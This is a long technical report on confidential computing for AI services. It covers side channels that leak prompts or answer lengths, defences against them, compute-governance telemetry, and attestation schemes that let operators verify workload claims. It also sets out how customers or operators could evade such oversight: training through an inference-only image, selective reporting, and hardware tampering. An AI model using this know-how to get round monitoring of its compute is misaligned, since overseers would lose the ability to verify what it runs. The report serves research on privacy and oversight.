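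The purpose of a job is mostly hidden, with at least one exception. Some AI services consist of several agents, programs that each use a language model and work together on a task. Their requests and answers cross the network in a pattern that varies by task. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify the task from encrypted traffic with 85–86% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Without message sizes, it still reached 54–59%.

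The classifier chose only from a fixed list of tasks, using traffic between the agents and the language model. An operator could observe that traffic if the agents and the model ran on separate machines in its data centre, but not if they all ran inside one CVM, because their messages would never reach the network.

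## What do the remaining signals reveal about customers, and could they be hidden?

A malicious operator could recover most of the text of some customers' prompts, even from an encrypted virtual machine. Researchers showed this in 2026 by watching which parts of memory a program used while it prepared prompts for a language model. Software can block this method with modest overhead. Ordinary metadata reveal much less, such as the rough length of a question or an answer, but some are harder to hide.

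### Reading prompts from memory accesses

Language models work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits each prompt into tokens and looks up their numbers in a table. The tokenizer normally runs on the CPU, inside the CVM. Encryption hides what the CVM's memory contains, but the host can sometimes work out which parts of that memory a program is using. Looking up different words uses different parts of the table, so the sequence of lookups can reveal the prompt.

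In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) acted as the operator and monitored virtual machines running with Intel TDX. From one recording of each prompt, they reconstructed prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. They note that a confidential GPU would not have prevented this, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU before the model starts.

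An operator would have to install monitoring software on the host and direct it at a particular customer to get this information, which would not appear in its routine records. The test machines also had only one virtual processor each, and a busy service that tokenizes many prompts at once might be harder to follow.

Software that saves time by skipping work can leak in a similar way. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) again acted as the operator of a machine with TDX on. The model ran entirely on the CPU, with software that skipped the parts of the model each token did not need. Because the skipped parts depended on the text, the researchers could recover both prompts and answers, scoring above 0.95 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between texts. They needed a copy of the model's weights, which is easy to get for the many services built on public models. A model that runs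 on a confidential GPU should be safe from this method, because the host cannot observe accesses inside the GPU's memory.

The processor makers leave the problem to software developers. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026), named after the paper, states that software inside the protected machine can prevent the leak. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes the attack techniques as already known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. That advice is hard to follow, as *SNPeek* (2025), which measures leaks from SEV-SNP machines, describes the available fixes as either not general enough or too slow for practical use.

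### What a neighbouring customer can learn

Other researchers have studied what one customer can learn about another on the same hardware. Two studies from late 2026 inferred the length of another customer's prompts or answers, but neither used confidential computing.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) used a GH200, a module that joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU. The observer and the victim had separate slices of the GPU, created with MIG, but the slices still shared the driver and some of the hardware that moves data between CPU and GPU memory. Activity in one slice therefore delayed transfers in the other.

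The observer could use these delays to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's machines and tested it on another's, compared with 5% for guessing. They also estimated the combined length of a prompt and its answer with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they tested this on only 20 prompts to one small model that handled one request at a time.

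NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers respond that the leak does not require a shared NVLink connection. The same setup could not occur in confidential mode, however, because that mode does not support MIG.

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each customer a whole GPU in the same server. The observer repeatedly timed its own GPU's reads from the server's main memory. These reads slowed when the neighbour's GPU sent a lot of data through the same memory controller, so the observer could measure how long the neighbour's model spent generating an answer.

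The estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Some models refuse improper requests in a sentence or two but answer proper ones at length. For these models, the observer could tell refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method failed on about a third of new runs and needed gaps of a couple of seconds between requests. It also worked only when the victim's software kept sending data to main memory, as it might if the model did not fit on the GPU. Against a standard production setup with vLLM, the observer did no better than chance.

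Song and colleagues separated the customers by process, container or user account, and did not test CVMs. Encryption would not stop two CVMs from competing for the same memory controller. But the signal depended on how many different memory pages the victim's GPU accessed, and bounce buffers might reduce that number by reusing the same memory.

The operator can estimate an answer's length more directly if it can see the small results that the GPU sends back after each step. On a server that handles one request at a time, counting these transfers would give the length in tokens. Any one answer would be much harder to follow with many requests running together.

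### The cost of hiding memory accesses

The standard defence against leaks like the tokenizer's is oblivious memory, usually called ORAM. It stores a table in shuffled order and adds dummy lookups, so the observer sees the same kind of pattern whatever the program looks up.

Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer of this kind and considered the slowdown acceptable, since running the model takes much longer than tokenizing the prompt. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*. They found that a standard design made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower, so users waited about three times as long on average for the first token of an answer.

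Their own design, OTRO, relies on a tokenizer's table never changing. It keeps dozens of copies of the table, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles used copies while others serve lookups. It also splits a long prompt into chunks so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

They tested it in a TDX virtual machine with an H100, assuming that the operator was the observer and that traffic between the CPU and the GPU was encrypted. For three of the four models, protection roughly doubled the wait for the first token on 2,000-word prompts and had almost no effect on the longest ones. The fourth, a small model called Gemma-3-4B, remained 1.4 to 1.9 times slower even on long prompts, because the GPU processed the text faster than the CPU could reshuffle the copies. The copies took up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which is little for a server of this kind.

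OTRO still leaves the length of the prompt visible. To measure how much this matters, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real chatbot prompts and assumed that the operator had the full list and wanted to identify which one a customer had sent.

| What the operator knows | Remaining uncertainty | Equivalent number of equally likely prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list | 14.29 bits | 20,000 |
| Length in bytes | 5.54 bits | 47 |
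| Length and exact number of table lookups | 1.60 bits | 3 |
| Length and padded number of lookups | 5.53 bits | 46 |

An operator can learn about a prompt by counting lookups, because the number depends slightly on the prompt's words as well as its length. OTRO hides the exact number by adding dummy lookups, which take up to 92 milliseconds per prompt but mostly run while the GPU is busy.

These figures overstate the danger of length alone, because no operator has a complete list of what customers might type. They are more relevant to automated services that repeatedly send the same few hundred prompts.

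### Padding, fixed timing and noise

A customer could make length much less informative by rounding it up. If a service padded every prompt to the next power of two, prompts between 100 and 100,000 bytes would fall into 11 sizes. These would reveal at most 3.5 bits, compared with 8.75 bits for exact lengths in the chatbot test. Padding would at most double a prompt's size, and even the largest padded prompt would take about 13 microseconds to cross a link that carries 10 GB per second.

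Processing time can still reveal a prompt's length. At the speeds assumed earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, eight H100s take about 22 milliseconds to process a prompt of 500 tokens and 220 milliseconds for one of 5,000. To hide the difference, the service would have to delay its reply to the shorter prompt by about a fifth of a second.

Random padding is usually weaker than rounding to fixed sizes. *Whisper Leak* (2025) examines what someone watching a chatbot's encrypted network traffic can infer about the topic of a conversation. The researchers measured success with a score that combines how many of the target conversations the observer finds with how often it is right. Three defences lowered the score only slightly:

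| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Sending fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Extra data |

An observer who can repeat a measurement can average away random noise. Averaging 100 recordings of the same event cuts the error from independent noise to a tenth of its size in a single recording.

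Gu and colleagues suggest either handling the driver's small memory transfers in constant time or adding noise. They do not measure the overhead, but constant-time handling would probably add little delay. An extra tenth of a millisecond for each of the 4,394 transfers in their test would add less than half a second in total.

A steady stream of dummy messages could hide the timing of an inference service's small results while using a tiny share of the link's capacity. But it could not hide the loading of a 140 GB model unless the customer kept the link full all the time.

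The defences between neighbours are simpler. Song and colleagues found that the timing signal almost disappeared when the two GPUs used different memory controllers. The operator can arrange this, but it limits where customers can be placed. Alternatively, the customer's software can keep a constant 256 MiB of memory in use, and with this defence the observer did no better than guessing. The researchers did not measure how much this would slow a real service.

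### Which signals could anyone close?

| Signal | Who could hide it | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers of driver commands | NVIDIA | Encrypt them in the driver and firmware | Not measured |
| Duration of the driver's transfers | NVIDIA | Fixed timing | Probably small |
| Tokenizer's memory accesses | Customer | Oblivious memory | Slower first token on short prompts, 1.2–2.4 GB |
| Traces of CVM activity in the CPU's cache | Intel | Redesign the cache | New processors |
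| Prompt length | Customer | Round it up and delay short replies | Up to twice the data, slower replies |
| Contention between customers | Operator | Separate memory controllers | Less choice in placing customers |
| Timing of large transfers | Customer, partly | Constant dummy traffic | Most of the link's capacity |
| Power | Customer, partly | Constant dummy computation | Electricity and wear |
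| Number of GPUs and length of rental | Nobody | | |

Apart from privacy, NVIDIA has a strong reason to encrypt the driver's headers and queue positions. Gu and colleagues found that the host can alter them as well as read them, which could let a malicious operator repeat, reorder or drop commands to the GPU. Encrypting the data they describe does not prevent this.

Hiding the signals at the bottom of the table means wasting resources. A customer could hide that a server with eight H100s is idle by running dummy calculations at full power, but this would use about 120 kWh more per day. A customer could also make the rental records misleading by renting GPUs it does not need or splitting a job among several accounts, but each operator would still know exactly what it had rented to each account.

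### A flaw to repair or a means of oversight?

Security researchers generally regard the remaining metadata as a problem still to be solved. Gu and colleagues want it hidden because it can help an attacker infer what the GPU is computing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists leaks from token-by-token inference among six open problems.

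People who work on compute governance (the oversight of AI through the hardware it needs) want some of these signals to stay visible. An operator or inspector who can recognise a large training run from its power use doesn't need to read the customer's code or data. Gargiulo and Kulp describe GPU telemetry as "privacy-preserving" for this reason.

They also cite research that used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and weights, and other work, including a paper Kulp co-wrote, that reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model processed each token. So whether telemetry preserves privacy depends on which signals someone records and in how much detail. Readings of memory use taken once a second are unlikely to reveal a prompt, but nobody has shown the same for a probe that measures electrical current ten million times a second.

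Power readings can also reveal more than the type of work. *Energon* (2025) reports that several well-known language models produced visibly different power traces on an A40, an older GPU without confidential computing. An operator that suspected a customer of running one of a few public models might identify it by comparing traces. Traces of known models would help much less in identifying a private one.

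Protecting customers' privacy and overseeing large training runs conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly involve different signals. Driver headers and tokenizer lookups are of little use for detecting a large training run, so NVIDIA and its customers could hide them without weakening oversight much. The operator will still know the number of GPUs, the length of the rental and the total electricity used, which are the most useful facts for judging a job's size.

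The main dispute is over detailed power readings and traffic timing, which can help identify training but can also expose a customer's activity. If these signals are left visible to an inspector, they are also visible to a dishonest employee of the operator or an intruder who has taken over the host. But a customer that hides them all removes most of the evidence that could support its account of what it is doing.

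### Would coarser readings satisfy both sides?

Recording a signal less often usually protects individual users before it stops being useful for oversight. For example, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an A100 server on which an ordinary user account could read the GPU's total power every 20 milliseconds. An hourly energy total would replace 180,000 of these readings with one number.

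The table estimates what power readings taken at different intervals can reveal. Only the top row's claim that training can be recognised comes from a direct test, by Gargiulo and Kulp.

| Time between readings | What an overseer could learn | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 26 microseconds | Whether one GPU is training | Possibly details of the model |
| 20 milliseconds | Individual training steps | Start and end of single requests on a quiet server |
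| 1 second | Training steps longer than about two seconds | Length of long requests on a quiet server |
| 1 hour | Upper limit on computation, long idle periods | Daily changes in demand |

Hourly energy totals hide individual requests well on a busy server. A request that raises a GPU's power by 600 watts for ten seconds uses about 1.7 watt-hours, or 0.24% of what an H100 can use in an hour. Normal variation in the server's other work would usually mask it. The operator might still notice it on an otherwise idle server.

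The drawback for oversight is that an operator can tell almost nothing about the type of work from an hourly energy total or from average power. Hourly totals of the traffic between a customer's own servers would help. If a training run exchanged 140 GB of updates every ten seconds, it would send about 50 TB an hour, whereas an inference service that fits on one server would send almost nothing to the customer's other servers. A large inference service that spreads one model across several servers could also produce a high total, so a high total would give the operator grounds to ask the customer about the job but not to conclude that it was training.

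Some totals are commercially sensitive even when they reveal nothing about individual users. The vLLM service in the earlier example returned about 68 MB of results an hour, or 17 million tokens at four bytes each. An operator that sold its own AI service could use this figure to estimate a competitor's sales. Energy totals are a less precise measure of demand because the energy needed per token varies.

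The most promising signals for both sides are therefore probably the number of GPUs, rental hours, hourly energy use and hourly traffic between servers, collected only for large customers. Together they would support an estimate of a job's size and some suspicion about its type, while exposing little about the people who use the service.

A meter could also take fast readings, check them for the rhythm of training, and report only the result once an hour. This would preserve more of the information that oversight needs. But an operator that owns the meter could keep the fast readings, so the customer would need a way to verify that the meter deletes them.

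## Could attestation carry workload claims to the operator?

Attestation could show an operator what kind of job a customer ran and roughly how much computation it used, but today it shows neither. It proves to the customer that a machine has the right firmware, software and settings. To be useful to the operator, it would also have to include a trustworthy measurement of the job itself. Researchers have built parts of such a system, mostly to prove how a model was trained or tested.

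### What a GPU attestation report contains

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU that supports confidential computing. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash of a file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so the attestation key depends on both the chip and its firmware.

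Gu and colleagues traced how a customer's software checks an H100:

1. The checking program, which can run inside the CVM, collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce, the driver and firmware versions, and up to 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
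4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.
5. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to a state in which it accepts work.

The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, a guide for customers, shows the full output of such a check. The output lists the GPU's identifier, driver version 550.144.03, the firmware version and the result of each signature test, then confirms that the GPU is in the expected state. On an eight-GPU server, the tool checks every GPU and the four switch chips that connect them. The check normally runs before the job starts, so the output would be the same whether the customer was about to train a model or serve one.

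The CVM has its own attestation. On an Intel machine, the processor's security software hashes the CVM's starting image when the host launches it. A program inside the CVM can later request a quote, a signed record that contains this hash and 64 bytes that the program chooses. Those 64 bytes can hold a hash of a longer message, so the program can attach any statement. The signature shows which CVM made the statement, but not whether the statement is true.

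Many customers leave the checking to an attestation service, which returns a signed summary called a token. NVIDIA's tokens give the GPU's model and identity, the driver and firmware versions, the nonce, an expiry time, and whether the measurements matched. They also show whether the GPU started securely and had debugging turned off. They have no field for the type of job, the number of operations, or the time the GPU spent working.

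### The operator as relying party

Anyone with the manufacturers' public certificates can check a signed report, so the operator could be the relying party instead of the customer. The operator would send the nonce, and the CVM would send back the evidence. On Intel machines, the operator's host already carries the CVM's request to the software that signs the quote. The difficulty is deciding what the evidence should contain and giving the operator a reason to believe it.

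O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide the possible content into three kinds:

- **Compute accounting** gives a signed measurement of how much computation a job used.
- **Workload classification** shows whether a job was AI, and if so whether it was training or inference.
- **Detailed workload verification** covers the model or data, for example whether the customer ran a certain safety test.

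To account for compute, an operator needs only a trustworthy count of how much each job used. More detailed verification requires a program that can examine the customer's code and data, and that the customer trusts not to leak them.

Much of the research on such claims concerns treaties between rival countries, where the party making the claim owns the chips and could physically tamper with them. A cloud customer normally has only remote access to GPUs in the operator's building, so physical tampering is less of a concern for an operator checking its customers' claims. A regulator that also distrusted the operator would not have this advantage.

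Four designs could give the operator a workload claim:

| Design | What the operator must trust | What the operator learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software image | The processor's maker and whoever reviewed the image | Which software the CVM started with | Possible with current hardware |
| Reporting program in the CVM | The same, plus the GPU's readings and the barrier that keeps the customer from changing them | Totals, and perhaps the type of job | Prototypes for related claims |
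| Meter in GPU firmware | The GPU's maker | Operations, and perhaps the type of job | Proposed |
| Training records checked later | Whoever makes and rechecks the records | How the customer trained a particular model | Prototypes on small models |

### An approved software image

The operator and the customer could agree on everything the CVM will run, such as an inference server that contains no training code. A reviewer they both trust examines the software image and publishes its hash. The customer starts a CVM from the image, the operator sends a nonce, and the CVM returns a quote containing the nonce and the hash. If the hash matches the published one, the operator knows which software the CVM started with.

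The operator does not need to see the software. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes property attestation, in which a trusted authority supplies the hashes that correspond to a property. For example, an auditor could certify that the image with a certain hash can only serve models, while the customer keeps its source code private.

This works only if the software has a narrow purpose, because the hash of general-purpose software does not determine what the software later does. A typical AI image includes Python and a library such as PyTorch, which can both train and run models. The image's hash is the same whichever the customer does. The CVM could also record the hash of each script it loads, but a script can fetch new instructions over the network.

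*AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids this problem by restricting what users can do. It is a prototype training service that signs a record of each run. Users can upload data and settings, but they cannot run their own code or log in to the machine, and a fixed program does the training. The prototype does not yet run inside a CVM, though its design allows for it.

Customers could use an image that only runs inference to train a model if they can load new weights as often as they like. An outside program could make many small changes to the model, have the server test each version, and keep the changes that helped. This would be slow, but the server would only run inference. The image could prevent this by accepting one set of weights each time it starts and including their hash in the quote.

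*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to a similarly narrow question, whether a safety filter ran alongside an AI agent. Like the monitor Kimpson tested, an approved image would suit a steady service much better than research that changes constantly.

### A reporting program inside the CVM

A more flexible image could contain a small reporting program that monitors whatever the customer runs. The program would read the GPU's power draw, memory use and utilisation from the driver, add these up, sign the totals with a key created inside the CVM, and send them to the operator. The quote would contain the program's hash, as part of the image, and the hash of its public key, so the operator could tell that the totals came from the approved program.

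The operator would regain readings that it loses under pass-through, including most of the nine signals behind the 98.2% accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari reported. The detailed performance counters would still be unavailable, and nobody seems to have tested their classifier in a CVM. The program could also run a classifier on the readings and release only the result.

Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements for telemetry that a relying party can trust:

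- **Protected readings.** The monitor must get its readings from a source that the monitored party cannot change.
- **A signed channel.** A key rooted in the hardware must sign the readings, with nonces so that nobody can replay an earlier, innocent recording.
- **An attested monitor.** Attestation must cover the monitoring software and its classifier, or someone could install a version that labels everything as inference.

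A CVM can meet the second and third requirements with existing hardware. The first is harder because the customer normally has full administrative control inside the CVM and could replace the driver's software library with one that returns false figures. To prevent this, the image would have to keep the driver and the reporting program out of the customer's control and run the customer's software with restricted rights. The customer would then have less control than people usually expect over a rented machine.

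A reporting program could also learn about a job more directly than through telemetry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that the customer declare whether each job is training or inference, and where in memory it keeps the weights and data. Trusted system software would then check the declaration against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the regular exchange of updates between GPUs should involve the memory that the customer declared as weights.

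The software could not assume that whatever leaves the cluster at the end is the trained model. A customer could disguise weights as harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appeared as input. Baker and colleagues consider recognising disguised weights and data an unsolved problem.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests simpler ways to begin. Developers could share attested logs with auditors, who would review them manually. Later, a program could scan the code and usage data, or check only the facts that a developer chose to claim.

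### What the prototypes can attest

Chantasantitam and colleagues have built the closest working example, on an Intel server with one H100. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning a model, and supplies a nonce. Software inside the CVM runs the operation and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then adds the operation's name, the nonce and the hashes to the data that the quote covers.

For a training run, the hashes cover the dataset, settings, model design and finished weights. For inference, they cover the prompt, model and answer. An operator that received the quote would learn which type of operation the software had carried out, but would not see the text or the weights. It would not learn how many arithmetic operations the job took, though the software could probably be extended to count them.

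The prototype trained a model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned three others with about 4 to 8 billion. Attestation added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, but some work on large datasets slowed much more. If a dataset fits in the CVM's protected memory, the software can hash it once. If it stays on disk, the host could change it at any time, so the software has to hash each record when reading it. In one test on a large collection of books, this raised the time to calculate statistics from 332 minutes to 577. *Sentry* (2025) speeds up such hashing by doing it on the GPU.

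Other researchers have focused on what a record should contain. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that list a training run's data, code, software versions, settings, type of accelerator, and start and end times. The signature ties each record to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. The records omit the number of accelerators and the total operations, which an operator would also want.

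Inference has fewer products of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor that supplies a certificate linking each answer to its prompt, the model's weights and the protected environment that produced it. The closest features were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning. An operator probably does not need a certificate for every answer, because it would learn more about the size of the job from one signed total per day or week.

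### A meter in the GPU's firmware

If the GPU itself did the counting, the operator would not have to trust any software in the CVM. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that meters clock cycles or another measure of activity. The chip would have its own key pair, share the public key in advance, and sign each reading with the private key. The operator would send a nonce, directly or through the CVM, and receive a signed count that the customer could not change.

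NVIDIA already has much of what it would need, since its GPUs run signed firmware, hold a secret key and produce signed reports. The existing measurements would not work as a meter, because the checking program compares each one with a fixed reference value, and a running total has no such value. The report would therefore need a field for plain numbers.

A good meter would count operations separately for each numerical precision, because the operator cannot get these counts from rental records. A meter that counted only clock cycles would show that the GPU was running, but not how much of that time went to useful arithmetic and how much to waiting for memory.

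Firmware could also classify the job from the chip's own measurements, an approach that O'Gara and colleagues discuss. The classifier could use detailed counters inside the chip and report only a label, which might address NVIDIA's reason for disabling those counters. But each GPU can measure only its own share of a job, so the operator would have to combine reports from many GPUs to judge the job's size.

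Nobody seems to have built such a meter into a data centre GPU. If NVIDIA's current chips can count the right events, a firmware update might be enough to add one. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that NVIDIA once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. If the chips need new hardware, the change would take much longer. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data centre GPUs shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

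### Training records that someone checks later

Shavit proposed a system in which the chip records small pieces of evidence and an inspector interprets them afterwards. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, the GPU's firmware pauses the job and copies the part of the model's weights that the GPU holds. The customer stores the copy, and the firmware keeps its hash.
2. The customer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
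3. An inspector later picks some GPUs, reads the hashes and asks for the transcripts that explain them.
4. The inspector reruns parts of each transcript, on computers that both sides trust, and checks that they lead to the recorded weights.

The pauses must come at random times, because a customer who could predict them could replace the weights just before each copy. A rerun would probably not reproduce the weights exactly, so the inspector would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

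The inspector can then use the size of the model and the number of tokens to calculate how much computation the run used. The inspector also learns about the data and settings, which no meter could reveal. Shavit intended these inspections for governments. An operator that relied on them would probably want an independent inspector to examine the transcripts, since customers use confidential computing to keep this information from the operator.

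Large runs are much easier to catch this way than small ones, because they involve more of the GPUs. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 H100s, each of which records its weights about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of finding a GPU from the run within a month, the inspector would have to check this many GPUs a year:

| Size of the training run | GPUs needed to finish it in a year | GPUs to inspect per year |
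|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 operations (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 operations (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 operations | 4,030 | 60 |

A cloud operator could avoid most of this sampling because it already has the GPUs in its buildings, and their firmware could send it every signed hash.

The firmware would have to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. It would also have to recognise jobs that have no weights, such as climate models. Shavit concludes that some GPUs would have to be exempt until someone finds a reliable way to tell these jobs apart.

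Researchers have since built prototypes that make training records without special GPU firmware. The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every step of a run. It multiplies the weights by fixed matrices to get a much smaller fingerprint, then adds the fingerprint's hash to a signed log. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without invalidating the later ones. The software also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared program would have produced the same result.

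Random replay is good at catching repeated cheating. If the software replays 1% of steps and always recognises a false one, a trainer who falsified a single step would escape detection 99% of the time, but one who falsified 500 would escape only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). Liu and Sharma also prove that any change to the weights that the fingerprint misses must affect many weights at once, which makes such a change easier for a replay to catch.

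Their software worked on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, a run took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The fast version uses a deliberately obscured program and relies on the assumption that the trainer can't forge or modify it. An operator might trust the system more if that program ran in a CVM.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a similar approach with GPUs that have no confidential mode. A protected program on the CPU keeps the official copy of the model and sends work to the GPU. It secretly picks some steps to recalculate, and issues a certificate at the end if all its results match the GPU's. The CPU is much slower than the GPU, so it can check only a small share of the steps.

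### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a customer rents eight servers, each with eight H100s, for one week to run a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. The customer wants to prove to the operator that the job was inference and used under 5 × 10^21 operations. The best way to support this claim with current hardware would be to run an approved inference image with a built-in reporting program.

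At the start, the operator sends a nonce to the CVM on each server. The reporting program creates a signing key and collects an attestation report from each of the server's GPUs. It puts a hash of the nonce, the public key and the GPU reports into the CVM's quote. The operator checks that the image is on the approved list and that the 64 GPUs are the ones it assigned to this customer. It records the time on its own clock.

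The programs count tokens during the week. At the earlier figure of 140 billion operations per token, a service that processes 30 billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10^21 operations.

At the end, the operator sends a second nonce. One reporting program collects the totals from the other seven and signs a statement like this:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of job | Inference |
| Computation | Under 5 × 10^21 operations |
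| Devices | The identities of the 64 GPUs |
| Time span | From the first nonce to the second |
| Software | The hash of the approved image |

A nonce alone proves only that the program signed the statement after receiving it. The signing key exists only in the CVMs' protected memory and disappears if they restart, so a valid signature at the end of the week shows that the CVMs from the start of the week are still running. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which a chip receives a password when it starts and must return it later. The statement gives an upper limit on the number of operations, not the exact count, so that the operator can't work out how many tokens the customer sold.

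The operator can now compare the claim with its own records. The customer rented 64 GPUs for 168 hours, or 10,752 GPU-hours, and the claim must account for all of them. If it covered only 60 GPUs, the other four could have done up to 4.8 × 10^21 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, almost as much as the customer claimed for the whole job.

The operator cannot confirm the number of operations from the rental record. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the 64 GPUs could have done 7.7 × 10^22 operations in a week, about 15 times the claimed limit. The operator could have confirmed a claim of less than 8 × 10^22 operations without attestation, but for any limit below the GPUs' maximum, it has to rely on the reporting program.

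The operator can partly check the program's figures against metered energy. If the program reports an average of 450 watts per GPU, that comes to about 4,800 kWh for the week. The measurements of idle H100 servers described earlier suggest that the other parts of each server draw at least 1.3 kW, which adds about 1,800 kWh. The operator's meters should therefore show about 6,600 kWh, or somewhat more if the processors and fans were busy. A reading of 10,000 kWh would suggest that the program's figures were wrong.

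A matching reading would support the energy figure but not the job type or operation count. The claim that the job is inference depends on the image being unable to train, and the operation count depends on the program counting tokens correctly.

### The machines that a claim leaves out

A true claim about one group of machines does not cover any others. The customer in the example could have trained a model that same week on GPUs rented under another account or from another company. O'Gara and colleagues warn that customers could report selectively or split their work among several data centres.

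*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a customer could show that it ran no hidden jobs. The customer supplies a signed receipt for every job. If the receipts account for all the computing its chips could have done, the chips had no capacity left for a hidden job. An owner of many chips could use the same method to show that it ran only scientific simulations in a given month.

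An operator can do this for the GPUs it rents out, because it knows the total. The receipts do not have to cover every GPU. In the earlier example, a customer with 10,000 H100s for 90 days could do up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations. To show that it did not use them for a training run of 10^26 operations, the customer needs receipts for only about 3,600 GPUs, because the other 6,400 could not do that many operations in 90 days even at full speed.

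Baker and colleagues suggest further ways to make sure no receipt is missing. A chip could keep a permanent count of the receipts it has issued, so that a gap in the numbering would reveal a missing one. It could also limit its own performance until it received confirmation that its latest receipt had arrived. These measures would matter most for chips outside a cloud, where no operator has a rental record to compare with the receipts.

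Hashes of the weights could connect receipts from different operators. If one operator's receipt ended with the same hash that began another's, both would belong to the same training run, and a regulator could add up their operation counts. This would work if a customer moved a half-trained model from one cloud to another and reported both parts. But the customer could hide the second part by leaving out its receipt, and the first operator would have no way to notice.

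Scher and Thiergart therefore treat locating AI chips as a separate task that must come first. Only someone who knew about every large cluster, and could demand receipts from all of them, could rule out a training run spread across several operators.

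## What could make an attested claim false?

A workload claim can be false even when every signature on it is valid. Somebody may have stolen a signing key, passed on evidence from a different machine, or altered the record of which software started. An operator can put a fair amount of trust in a well-designed claim from a customer, because the customer normally has no physical access to the server. A regulator has much less reason to trust a claim from an operator, who can open the server and attach devices to it.

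| Who would deceive whom | What the deceiver controls | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator deceives customer | Hardware and host software | The customer's data is in a protected machine |
| Customer deceives operator | Software in the CVM | The job was inference |
| Operator deceives regulator | Hardware, host software, rental records and meters | Nobody trained a large model here |
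| Operator and customer deceive regulator | All of these | The job was inference, and the operator's records agree |

### An operator spying on a customer

Chip makers built confidential computing to stop an operator from spying on a customer. The customer chooses the software in the CVM and also checks the evidence, so it has no reason to falsify anything inside, and the protections only have to keep the host out.

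A customer may have a reason to lie about the workload it runs inside the CVM, and the encryption that protects honest customers also prevents the operator from looking inside to check.

The design also depends on the operator not tampering with the hardware. After researchers attacked encrypted server memory with a device on the memory bus, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no mitigation. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). NVIDIA's stated protection against devices on that bus therefore depends on processors whose makers exclude such attacks from their security guarantees.

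This reliance is reasonable for most customers, because a large cloud company would lose a lot of business if customers caught it attaching spying devices to their servers. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications use confidential computing precisely to avoid trusting the operator. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) adds that the person with physical access could be a rogue technician, someone in the supply chain, or an operator acting under a government order.

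### A customer deceiving its operator

A dishonest customer would probably find it easiest to misuse software the operator has approved, since a matching hash does not prove how the software behaves. The customer could also try to break out of the restrictions that keep it from reaching the reporting program.

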